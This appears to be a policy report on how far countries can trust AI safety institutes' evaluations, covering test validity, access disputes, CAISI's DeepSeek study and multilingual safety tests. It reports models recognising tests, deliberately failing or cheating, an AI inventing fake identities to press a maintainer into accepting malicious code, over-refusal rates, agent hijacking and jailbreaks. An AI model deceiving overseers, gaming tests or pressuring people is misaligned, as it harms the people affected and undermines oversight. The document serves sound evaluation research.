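The modest benefit still contrasts with the models' exam results. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write the exam questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the hardest tasks. Some skills may also be easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

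The trial may equally have understated how much AI could help a more practised user. Participants had four hours of training in using the models, and 40 per cent of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work. The trial used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes more recent evidence from Anthropic on people using Mythos 5.2. In one exercise, teams had 16 hours to work on a problem about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for an earlier model. Yet no team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which technical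 details mattered. The evidence of a benefit rests on people's estimates of what could be done without the model, so it is weaker than a trial with a comparison group, but it suggests that the benefit is growing.

The gap between test and reality is probably smaller for hacking, because an agent can carry out an attack itself. Some gap remains because AISI's simulated networks had no security staff defending them. For the clinic assistant, the lesson from the biology trial is that a high score on medical questions does not show that patients will describe their symptoms well or follow the advice. To find out, the ministry would have to watch some patients use the assistant.

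### What a result can establish

A single real success proves that a model can do something under the test conditions, but even many failures don't prove that it never will. Part of the reason is statistical, as with the clinic assistant that could pass 300 questions and still fail patients. Somebody may also later use a better prompt, a bigger budget or a tool that the testers did not have.

| Result of a test | What could make it misleading | What a reader can conclude |
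|---|---|---|
| The model completed a dangerous task | It cheated, or the task was easier than real life | After a check for cheating, it can do this under these conditions |
| The model failed at a dangerous task | Too small a budget, poor prompts or deliberate failure | This amount of effort was not enough |
| The model behaved badly | The task was faulty, or the model thought it was a simulation | It can behave this way, and may do so with real people |
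| The model behaved well | It recognised the test | It can behave well, but may not when nobody is testing it |

The table helps explain why AISI's best-supported findings are warnings. A ministry that wants reassurance will not get it from any tester.

A model's failure on a test can still be useful evidence that it lacks a dangerous capability. In November 2024 AISI published a template for arguing that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities. Such an argument is plausible if a model fails even the easy steps of an attack after testers have tried hard to help it. Given the results on Zero Energy, developers of the leading models can hardly make this argument about hacking any more, but it may still work for smaller models or other dangers. A score that stops rising as the budget grows is also more reassuring than a low score at one small budget.

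A health ministry has to decide what failure rate it can accept from its AI assistant and who will catch the failures. It does not need proof that the assistant will never give dangerous advice, which it could not get for a human nurse either.

### What the institutes have changed

AISI has the most convincing answer to the first problem. It now tests leading models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks, and reports how results change with the budget. AISI says it is also trying to find the smallest budget that gives a reliable result, and to predict results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones. Smaller institutes would benefit most if this works.

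AISI checks for cheating with its automated monitor and by having staff read transcripts. CAISI has taken a similar approach in the United States, where NIST describes a tool that searches transcripts of past evaluations for cheating. These checks take time, and AISI worries that faster releases will put pressure on testers to skip them. The checks may also become less effective. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a paper by AISI researchers, reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

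AISI also publishes the uncertainty in its estimates. For its time horizons, it draws 1,000 random samples from its own tasks and runs, recalculates the result for each, and shows the range that contains 95 per cent of the results. This range shows only how much the result depends on which tasks AISI happened to choose. If the model recognised every test, or the budget was too small every time, all 1,000 samples would contain the same error.

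Nobody has a comparable answer to evaluation awareness yet. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need white-box access to deal with it. With that access, they could look for internal signs that the model recognises a test. They could also alter the model's internal workings during the test, which is called steering, to see whether its behaviour changes. Black-box testers cannot do either, which is a serious weakness in any plan that relies on a small national team to judge how a closed model behaves.

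### What would settle the matter

Two institutes could test the same version of a model separately, with neither seeing the other's results until both had finished. If AISI and CAISI agreed beforehand on the question and the maximum budget, but each chose its own prompts and tools, a large difference in their scores would show that the results depend heavily on the testers. The 2024 pilot with three institutes came close to this, but it used easy public questions. AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 jointly in July 2026, so that assessment could not serve as an independent check.

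Kimi K3 would have been a good candidate because it is an open-weight model. Closed models are harder. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, points out that some of Anthropic's main results depend on internal methods, large budgets or settings that ordinary customers cannot get. It adds that this is common in the industry, and that Anthropic discloses more than OpenAI and Google in some respects.

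A blind replication would mostly catch errors in budget, prompting and scoring. It would do little about evaluation awareness, because a model that recognises one institute's test will probably recognise the other's. To address that, testers have to compare their results with how models behave outside tests. Järviniemi and colleagues partly did this when their simulations reproduced the behaviour from a real incident, but that incident also began in a test, so it does not show how the model behaves at work in a hospital.

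Forecasts would be a tougher check. Before a model's release, an institute could write down how many attacks or accidents of a certain kind it expected in the next six months, and later publish how the forecast compared with what happened. The record so far suggests that such forecasts would be inaccurate. Help Net Security reported that AISI's forecasts of cyber progress were too low twice in a row, while experts in the biology trial expected the novices to do far better than they did. Those forecasts were about test scores and laboratory work. Real incidents would be harder to forecast, because victims do not always report attacks and often nobody can tell which model an attacker used. A good warning may also prevent the attacks it predicts, which would make the forecast look wrong.

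The institutes would need reliable counts of incidents from many places, and countries without an institute, such as Nigeria, could supply some of them.

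## Whether the testers' access and impartiality can be counted on

A valid test is of no use if the testers cannot get the model, or if they do not report results that would embarrass a company or an ally. In September 2026, AISI did not get access to an important Anthropic model, and the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from it. Doubts about impartiality are older, because AISI depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests and CAISI assesses Chinese models for a government that wants American ones to lead.

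### April to August 2026: Washington takes control

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, AISI received it for testing, but most governments did not. South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reports that Anthropic widened access in early June with two related models. Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, went on general sale, while Mythos 5 went only to approved partners.

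On 12 June the US government issued an export control order, and Anthropic switched off both models for all users. South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) links the government's approach to concern that military intelligence users in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse such systems. Two weeks after the order, the government let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, gave it only to vetted partners, and shared the partners' details with the authorities.

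The export restrictions were temporary, and AISI was testing Mythos 5 by late July, when the model caused most of the trouble in that month's incident. But the US government still had a say in who got the strongest models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report of 17 July that Anthropic and OpenAI needed official approval for the partners in their restricted programmes. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but did not publish it. So foreign governments could not look up what the Americans would test or how long the tests would take.

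### September and October 2026: AISI loses early access and gets it back

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that this had never happened before with an Anthropic model, and that similar American organisations did get access. In its announcement, Anthropic described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said it was working with the US government to reach more partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible.

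The EU was catching up at the same time. On 10 September an EU spokesman announced that ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, had received Mythos 5 and was testing it (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. The spokesman credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, though the European Commission's new legal powers over developers, in force since August, may have helped. ENISA's access was useful but late, since Mythos 5 was by then three months old and had a successor.

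On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior US official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official also gave the reason that "they're American companies". Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) reports that President Trump had objected to "globalist" organisations interfering in the development of American models.

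A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported a second refusal by Anthropic within a month.

It is unclear when the White House first made the request. Kommersant places it before Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1, but that model came out more than three weeks before Politico's report. Either the companies had known about the request for some time, or Anthropic withheld the model on its own initiative. The US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, which suggests the request predated the report.

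The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had changed its mind and developers could again give AISI early access. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026), so the reason for the change is unclear. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) called the change a big win for Britain, whose government was preparing to push for tougher AI security and international regulation.

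Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. It lasted 40 days if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1.

### The American argument for going first

A model like Mythos can find unknown flaws in software that the US government uses. Each extra organisation that holds the model is another place where someone could steal or misuse it. AISI had lost control of Mythos 5 only two months before Politico's report. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) notes that the White House was weighing such risks after a series of incidents. From Washington's position, asking for a few weeks to repair American systems first was not unreasonable.

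British hospitals and ministries run much of the same software, however, so Britain has as much reason to want an early warning. If the American review takes up all the time between a model's completion and its launch, AISI gets the model only when customers do. AISI could not even buy access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic supplied only to American organisations.

### What AISI missed

Mythos 5.1 is the only model that the press reports name as withheld. AISI could not check its safeguards or hacking ability before Anthropic's partners started using it, and does not seem to have published a separate assessment since. AISI also could not find out before the launch whether Mythos 5.1 was still as ready to attack real people as Mythos 5 had been in July.

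AISI would have missed some of this anyway. After the July incident, it paused its most dangerous hacking tests until about 1 October, so it could not have run them on Mythos 5.1 in September even with Anthropic's permission. Washington was the main obstacle to those tests for only about ten days. AISI continued other work during the pause, such as its September report on GPT-6 Astra.

AISI did regain access in practice. It tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it in November, and it tested GPT-6.2 Astra with the cyber safeguards off for its December report. The harm was probably small this time, because British testers lacked access to one model for several weeks and hardly anyone outside the United States could use it.

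### The consequences for countries that rely on AISI

A country that relies on AISI also relies on the US government, which can interrupt AISI's access to American models with an order or even a request. The country would have no part in the dispute and might not hear of it. In September the public learned of the gap in access from the press, and a ministry that did not follow British technology news could easily have taken AISI's silence about Mythos 5.1 as a good sign.

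Officials can avoid that mistake by checking whether and when AISI tested the exact version they are interested in. If it did not, they should treat the model as untested rather than safe. They also need a second source. CAISI is an awkward choice because it belongs to the government that caused the interruption, and much of the American testing is now classified. ENISA may become a better source if it publishes its results. Non-profit testers such as METR can help too, but a request from the White House could cut off their access in the same way.

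Open-weight models largely escape this problem, since nobody needs permission to test them.

### AISI's dependence on the companies

Even without pressure from Washington, AISI has an incentive to soften its criticism of the companies it tests, because it has to ask them for access to their next model. Unlike a bank facing an inspector, a developer can refuse AISI for any reason, including a harsh previous report. The House of Commons committee listed AISI's lack of power to compel access among the gaps in British law.

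AISI has published what it asks developers for, but its agreements with them do not seem to be public, so outsiders cannot check whether a developer may read a report before publication, delay it or remove parts of it. The AEF-1 standard for outside evaluators treats such questions as basic, and AISI would be more convincing if it answered them in every report.

Staff are another possible source of bias. Some of AISI's researchers came from the companies, and some may hope to work there later for higher pay. The Zero Energy report does not name its team, so readers cannot tell whether anyone who tested OpenAI's models used to work for OpenAI or holds its shares. AISI could reduce this worry by publishing its rules on shareholdings and on who may test a former employer's models.

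*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates AISI and five other arrangements for governing AI as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six criteria from political theory. It rates AISI adequate on accountability and on working at the right level of government, and strained on legitimacy, resilience and whether affected people can contest decisions. It rates AISI failing on "corrigibility", the power of outsiders to correct or stop an AI system, because AISI cannot compel access, require changes or block a release. The US medical device regulator is rated strong on both accountability and corrigibility.

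Rost also points out that nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when a developer declines to provide a model, and the September dispute supports this.

The ratings deserve less weight than the facts behind them because, as Rost acknowledges, they are one person's judgement. Some are also odd. Rost rates the companies' voluntary commitments above AISI on corrigibility because a company can at least correct its own model, but AISI's tests only add to that ability. Rost also describes the Network's coordination as increasingly nominal since the United States withdrew from joint testing, but AISI and CAISI tested a Chinese model together in July 2026.

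### Unwelcome findings about the companies

UK AISI has become more willing to name the models it tests. *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, its May 2024 update, used colours such as Red and Purple in place of the models' names. Its trends report of December 2025 still pooled most results. In 2026 AISI named the models in its hacking tests, its study of cheating and its report on the July incident.

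When an institute publishes a model's high score on a hacking test, that is weak evidence of the institute's independence. The score is a warning to the public, but it is also a sign to customers that the product is powerful, so the developer may welcome its publication. Published findings about bad behaviour and weak safeguards are stronger evidence.

AISI published damaging findings about Mythos 5 on 4 August and again on 23 October. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) describes how the model invented online identities to press a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own assessment, published alongside AISI's October report. AISI and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested, according to XenoSpectrum, but AISI did not adopt the company's more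 flattering explanation of why newer models behaved better.

AISI published its October report only 12 days after the news that it could have early access again. An institute that was afraid of losing Anthropic's cooperation might have waited. But Anthropic admitted the same behaviour, so AISI was not revealing something the company wanted to hide.

AISI has been more reserved about safeguards. It bypassed the safeguards of every system it had tested, but did not say which companies' products were easiest to break. It may have wanted to avoid helping criminals or offending a developer, and outsiders cannot tell which. They also cannot tell from the criticism AISI publishes how much it has left out.

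### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

A government tester may also favour its own country. The best-documented case is CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, published on 30 September 2025. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

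CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 sets of tests, some public and some that it had built privately with universities and other federal agencies. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights on its own machines. The results therefore describe the models as a ministry might install them, and may not apply to DeepSeek's own app.

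| Subject | What CAISI found | What a foreign buyer should bear in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering and hacking | The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model | These were the subjects with the largest gap |
| Cost | An American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance | The American model was GPT-5 mini, not the full GPT-5 |
| Hijacking of agents | DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions | The ratio does not show how often it happened |
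| Getting around refusals | The same model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for American models | CAISI used one common technique |
| Political narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | The press release mentions no equivalent test for American narratives |

The hijacking result is the most useful to a ministry planning to use agents, and it would also matter to a hospital in any country. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and gave away passwords.

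Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes a supporter who thought CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek confirmed long-standing warnings about Chinese models. The AI developer Eric Hartford argues the opposite in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, saying that CAISI found no malicious behaviour and no sign that the models sent data anywhere. He thinks the models were easier to talk out of refusing because DeepSeek had spent less on safety training. He also complains that CAISI did not test older American models for comparison or explain how it calculated its cost figure.

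Hartford is right that a weak safeguard is different from a hidden trap, and that the evidence did not justify Lutnick's warning about foreign AI in general. The evaluation covered one Chinese company, so it could not show that a French or Japanese model would be dangerous. But Hartford's complaint about cost is partly mistaken. Hartford says the claim is about the price per token, but NIST compared the cost of reaching a similar level of performance on 13 sets of tests. The reason for a weak safeguard also matters little to a hospital, which is exposed to the weakness either way.

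The numbers may well be sound, even though the government used them as an advertisement. National interest probably influenced the choice of questions more than the results. A foreign ministry in Nairobi might worry about propaganda from both Beijing and Washington, but CAISI's evaluation addressed only Beijing's. The evaluation included 190 political questions, according to i-HLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models*, and a ministry could write a similar set about American foreign policy for far less than a full evaluation would cost.

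### CAISI's later reports on Chinese models

CAISI has since published several findings that make Chinese models look better than the 2025 press release did. In its tests, Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26 per cent of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English. NIST reports that the model showed hardly any such bias in Spanish and Arabic. According to NIST, CAISI found in July 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 may be harder to hijack or talk into misbehaviour than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested.

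Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in ability. In its full report, CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written. Because that test is private, neither Z.ai nor anyone else who suspects bias can repeat it.

AISI's results on the same models offer a partial check. In April 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best models. In July AISI estimated the lag at between five and just over seven months, and rated GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks. The British figures are more favourable to the Chinese models, but CAISI's cover a wider range of subjects, so the difference is not good evidence of American bias. The difference would be more suspicious if the two institutes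 had used the same tasks.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

AISI and CAISI did use the same tasks in July 2026, because they tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. They published a preliminary assessment on 23 July, a week after the model's release and shortly before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. The assessment covered only hacking and used two tests, The Last Ones and ExploitBench. ExploitBench is a public test from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 real flaws in the software that runs web page code in Chrome. The model has to develop a working attack for each flaw, and it gets the highest mark if the attack lets it run any code.

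| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| ExploitBench, flaws on which it reached the highest level | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average progress out of 32 steps | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones, complete attacks | 1 of 10 | – | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

A dash means that the assessment's text gives no figure.

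Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, points out that the comparison did not name the American models. Readers cannot choose between them or check whether the institutes picked a fair set. The institutes had also switched off the American models' safeguards, so the table compares what the models can do, not what a customer would experience. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. UK AISI and CAISI disclosed these conditions and warned that their overall estimate for Kimi K3 was less certain than those for other models because it came from ExploitBench alone.

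It is hard to say which result the US government would have wanted. A finding that Chinese models are far behind helps American companies sell their products, and a finding that they are dangerous helps officials who want to restrict them. The assessment supports both findings. Kimi K3 was well behind, but it still took over a whole simulated network in one attempt out of ten, days before anyone could download it. For a country without an institute, the takeover matters more than the ranking, because its hospitals have to defend themselves against the model whichever country leads.

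AISI then published a result that was much more favourable to Moonshot. On 8 December, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (UK AISI, 2026) reported that Moonshot's next model had matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Moonshot had released the weights in November, five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5. AISI is evidently willing to report that a Chinese developer has caught up with last summer's best American model, though it presented the result as a warning.

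A Chinese state institute can test American open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, as freely as CAISI tests DeepSeek. But it has little chance of early access to the strongest American closed models, which the United States restricts partly to keep them from Chinese military users. Other governments are therefore likely to learn more from state testers about the faults of Chinese models than about those of American ones, even if every tester is honest.

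### Britain as an honest broker

Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI is well placed to act as an honest broker because neither AI superpower created it. The argument has some force, since Britain has no AI company comparable to OpenAI or Moonshot to protect, and AISI has publicly criticised American models.

But Britain isn't neutral between the United States and China. It shares intelligence with the United States, and AISI depends on American companies for its most important work. A joint assessment by two allies will not persuade Beijing. Britain also has a financial interest in AI testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a government estimate that the British market for checking AI systems could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. Findings that make outside testing look necessary would help that market grow.

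These interests could bias findings in different directions, which offers some protection. A country unsure whom to trust can give most weight to findings that go against the tester's interest, such as an American report that a Chinese model has become safer or a British one that embarrasses a company AISI depends on.

Open-weight models allow a more direct check. ExploitBench is public and GLM-5.2 is free to download, so a university with the right specialists could run the test itself. A score near 24 per cent would show that the result does not depend on who runs the test.

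### Rights of access, public refusals and rival testers

A legal right of access would remove AISI's need to stay on good terms with developers. Parliament could, for example, make testing a condition of selling a frontier model in Britain. Such a law would have helped in September, when the White House made a request that a company with a legal duty to Britain would have had good reason to decline. It would not have helped in June, because a British law cannot make an American company break an American export control order. In such a case, the most Britain could do is keep the model off its own market.

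A duty to disclose refusals would be less burdensome and would help other countries more. AISI could keep a public register of the models it had requested, with the date it received each one, whether the safeguards were off, and whether the developer could restrict publication. To protect commercial secrets, AISI could publish each entry on the day the model was released. Any health ministry could then have learned from the Mythos 5.1 entry on 1 September that AISI had not seen the model. If its agreements with developers allow it, AISI could start such a register without waiting for a law.

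Neither measure would show whether CAISI is fair to Chinese models. Checking that would require testers from rival states to examine the same models. CAISI and a Chinese institute could agree on a computing budget, each test gpt-oss and Kimi K3 on the same public questions, and publish on the same day. Similar scores from both would be hard to dismiss as propaganda. If each institute's results favoured its own country's model, they would have to exchange code to find out why, as the American, British and Singaporean teams did when their mathematics scores differed in 2024.

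Hacking would be a bad first subject, because neither government would want to show the other how it gets the best performance from an attacking model. Testing resistance to hijacking would be easier, since both countries want their agents to ignore hidden instructions. Singapore or Kenya could repeat the tests as a third party without needing anyone's permission.

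## Whether a result holds for another country's languages and systems

Some test results hold in another country almost unchanged, while others can stop holding as soon as the user changes language. Even if AISI tests a model well and honestly reports that it refuses nearly every dangerous request, a Nigerian health ministry still has to ask whether the model would refuse the same requests in Hausa, inside a product that a local company built on it.

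### Hacking results travel best

Findings about hacking carry over well to other countries, since computers in Lusaka and London run much of the same software. TechSpot, a technology news site, reported in June 2026 that about 150 organisations with access to Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems. The ability that AISI measured on simulated networks therefore extends to many real networks. The figure is weaker evidence about other countries because TechSpot doesn't break it down by country.

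Some attacks also depend on deceiving people. A criminal who wants a password from a nurse in Kano may have to write a convincing message in Hausa, and testing a model in English does not measure whether it can help with that. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, adds that English tests may understate what a model can do with knowledge that exists mainly in other languages. The harm an answer can do also depends on local conditions. In a country with few controls on biological materials, a reply that looks low-risk elsewhere could give an attacker real help.

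### The Network's test in ten languages

The Network's members tested safeguards across languages in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. Singapore's institute ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

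The English set had 699 prompts. Of these, 251 were jailbreaks, which try to make a model ignore its instructions, for instance by asking for a password it has to keep secret. Another 148 concerned privacy, and intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime had 100 each. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts with help from software and native speakers, but they translated only part of the set into some languages, such as Cantonese and Farsi.

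A third AI model and people from the member institutes each graded the replies, and the people's grade counted when the two differed. A reply was acceptable if it was relevant and did not help anyone do harm, so a model could pass without refusing.

On average, people accepted 85.1 per cent of one model's replies and 73.7 per cent of the other's. The report does not identify which model was which. Results in most languages, including Japanese and Mandarin, were slightly worse than in English, but all were within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English result. The models did worst on jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of them handled only about half of these acceptably. On privacy, however, the English score was about 8 per cent below that of the best other language for one model and 14 per cent below for the other.

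| Language | Marked by | Grader disagreed with people | A difference from English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Japan | 18.9% | 64% of jailbreaks worked on one model, against 26% in English |
| Telugu | Canada | 15.0% | Over 75% of one model's replies were in English |
| Mandarin | Australia | 10.6% | Both models did worse than in English |
| Farsi | Canada | 8.9% | 21 replies were unacceptable where the English reply was acceptable |
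| French | France | 8.3% | 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaks, 6 to 8 points better on private information |
| Korean | South Korea | 6.7% | 98 jailbreaks worked only in Korean, 29 only in English |
| Kiswahili | Kenya | 5% or less | More replies repeated the question or answered a different one |
| Cantonese | Canada | 5% or less | Unacceptable replies were about as common as in English |
| Malay | Singapore | 5% or less | Models more often gave a warning and then the harmful details |

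In the French row, defence against jailbreaks was weaker than in English, but protection of private information was better. These differences nearly cancelled out, so the average gap across all tasks was only about one point, which hides the weakness against jailbreaks.

### What the markers found in the replies

In Japan's results, an automated grader missed more than half of the replies that people judged unacceptable. On 400 Japanese prompts, people judged 81 of one model's replies unacceptable, and the grader flagged 41 of them. For the other model, it flagged 11 of 30. It flagged no acceptable replies, so anyone relying on it would have put the first model's failure rate at 10 per cent instead of 20. These figures may overstate the grader's accuracy, because the people marking the replies could see its verdicts. The grader did better on Kiswahili, which has far less digital text than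 Japanese, so a ministry cannot assume that automated grading works in a language just because it is widely used.

Some replies counted as harmless only because they were unintelligible. The Canadian specialist who marked the Telugu replies found many that were unrelated to the question and contained nothing harmful. Very few replies stated that the model did not understand Telugu, although that would have been the best answer to most of the prompts. A reply can be rated harmless for these reasons and still serve a patient asking about a medicine badly.

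Translation changed the meaning of some prompts. One English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means "copy", which sounds innocent. Local law also mattered. A prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* was meant to test respect for copyright, but the Canadian team pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Adan and colleagues raise a similar doubt about AfroBench, a test in 64 African languages. Many of its tasks were adapted from English, so low scores could be due to the adaptation rather than the model.

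The Network's scores come from a single run per language, most languages had few markers, and both models date from 2024. The jailbreak prompts also put the operator's instructions and the user's message into one block of text. Real products normally keep them separate, so the two models might resist jailbreaks better there than they did in the test.

### Newer studies of low-resource languages

*LSR* (2026) tested models in English and four low-resource West African languages, meaning languages with little digital text for models to learn from. The models refused about 90 per cent of harmful requests in English but only 35 to 55 per cent in the other languages. The test runs on AISI's free Inspect software, so a small national team could repeat it on a newer model.

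A model that fails to refuse a harmful request does not always give a dangerous answer. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) put 100 harmful requests to four open-weight models in English and Somali. The refusal rate was 40 to 93 percentage points lower in Somali. But three of the models, when they failed to refuse, mostly produced text that was incoherent, off-topic or in the wrong language.

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that three older open-weight models never refused a request in Yoruba, though they refused many in English. According to the paper, a low rate of harmful answers often reflects poor comprehension, so it recommends reporting how well a model understood the questions alongside any safety score. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, however, understood the requests and resisted most attacks in Yoruba, Nigerian Pidgin and English.

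If safety fell by a predictable amount outside English, a ministry could subtract that amount from a foreign score. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* They sent models from five companies harmful requests in ten languages, repeating each request ten times, and collected 1.9 million responses. They counted each combination of a model and its settings, such as how random its output was, as a separate configuration.

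Of the 61 configurations, 22 were least safe in English. OpenAI's GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, but across all configurations of xAI's Grok, harmful requests succeeded 22.0 per cent of the time in English and 12.3 per cent in Bengali. Poor comprehension does not seem to explain Grok's lower rate in Bengali, because only 2.2 per cent of the Grok responses that the researchers checked showed a failure to understand.

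The 22 configurations that were least safe in English include several of the same model, and 16 are versions of Grok. When Zhang and colleagues used a different set of requests, the number least safe in English was again 22, but more of them came from OpenAI. Subtracting a fixed amount from the English safety score to estimate safety in another language therefore wouldn't work for all these models.

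A health ministry also has to worry about models refusing harmless requests. *IndicSafe* (2026) found that one small Mistral model refused 61.6 per cent of such requests in Punjabi. *HealMed* (2026) found much lower refusal rates on medical questions when it tested four commercial models in nine languages, with 400 questions in each. GPT-4o refused 2 per cent of the questions in Zulu, 1.5 per cent in Swahili and none in English, while the newer GPT-5.4 refused 0.06 per cent overall. The ministry's clinic assistant will therefore probably answer its patients, but these figures do not show whether the answers are right.

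### From the model to the product

A company that builds a clinic assistant takes somebody else's model and first gives it standing instructions, such as to discuss only medicines and to refer emergencies to a hospital. A model that discussed weapons in a test might decline to do so under these instructions, or a user might persuade it to ignore them.

The company may then connect the assistant to patient records and the web. Each connection gives an attacker a new place to hide instructions, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that screening designed for English may miss hidden text in another language. The company may also train the model further on local conversations, which can improve its Hausa but can also make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, even if the training material is harmless.

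A test result can depend more on filters outside the model than on the model itself. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 14 models 2,680 harmful prompts in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, and scored the responses from 0 for full compliance to 1 for refusal. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00, but the developers' filters had blocked every prompt before it reached the models. The test therefore did not measure how either model would behave when accessed through a service without those filters.

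A perfect score can also be the wrong goal. One of the test's categories covers advice in heavily regulated fields, including medicine, and a model gets full marks there for refusing to give it, which would make a clinic assistant useless.

Finally, the developer may update the model or its filters after the ministry has approved the product, so the contract should require notice of changes.

### One model under two names

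Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two products, released on 9 November 2026, are the same underlying model. As with version 5, Fable is available to everyone and has stronger safeguards than Mythos, which is available only to approved organisations. In version 5.2, these stronger safeguards are against misuse in hacking and biology.

A test report that named only "Claude 5.2" could mislead readers, because results for Mythos 5.2 may not apply to Fable 5.2, or the reverse. A report on what Mythos can do to a computer network is a good guide to what a criminal could do with the model after getting past its safeguards, but not to what an ordinary Fable customer can do. A report that Fable refuses to write malicious code would not cover a security contractor who uses Mythos on a hospital's network.

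A product's name may not identify the model that produced a reply. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer queries on some sensitive topics instead. The safeguards that triggered this switch were cautious and sometimes caught harmless requests, but on average they activated in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

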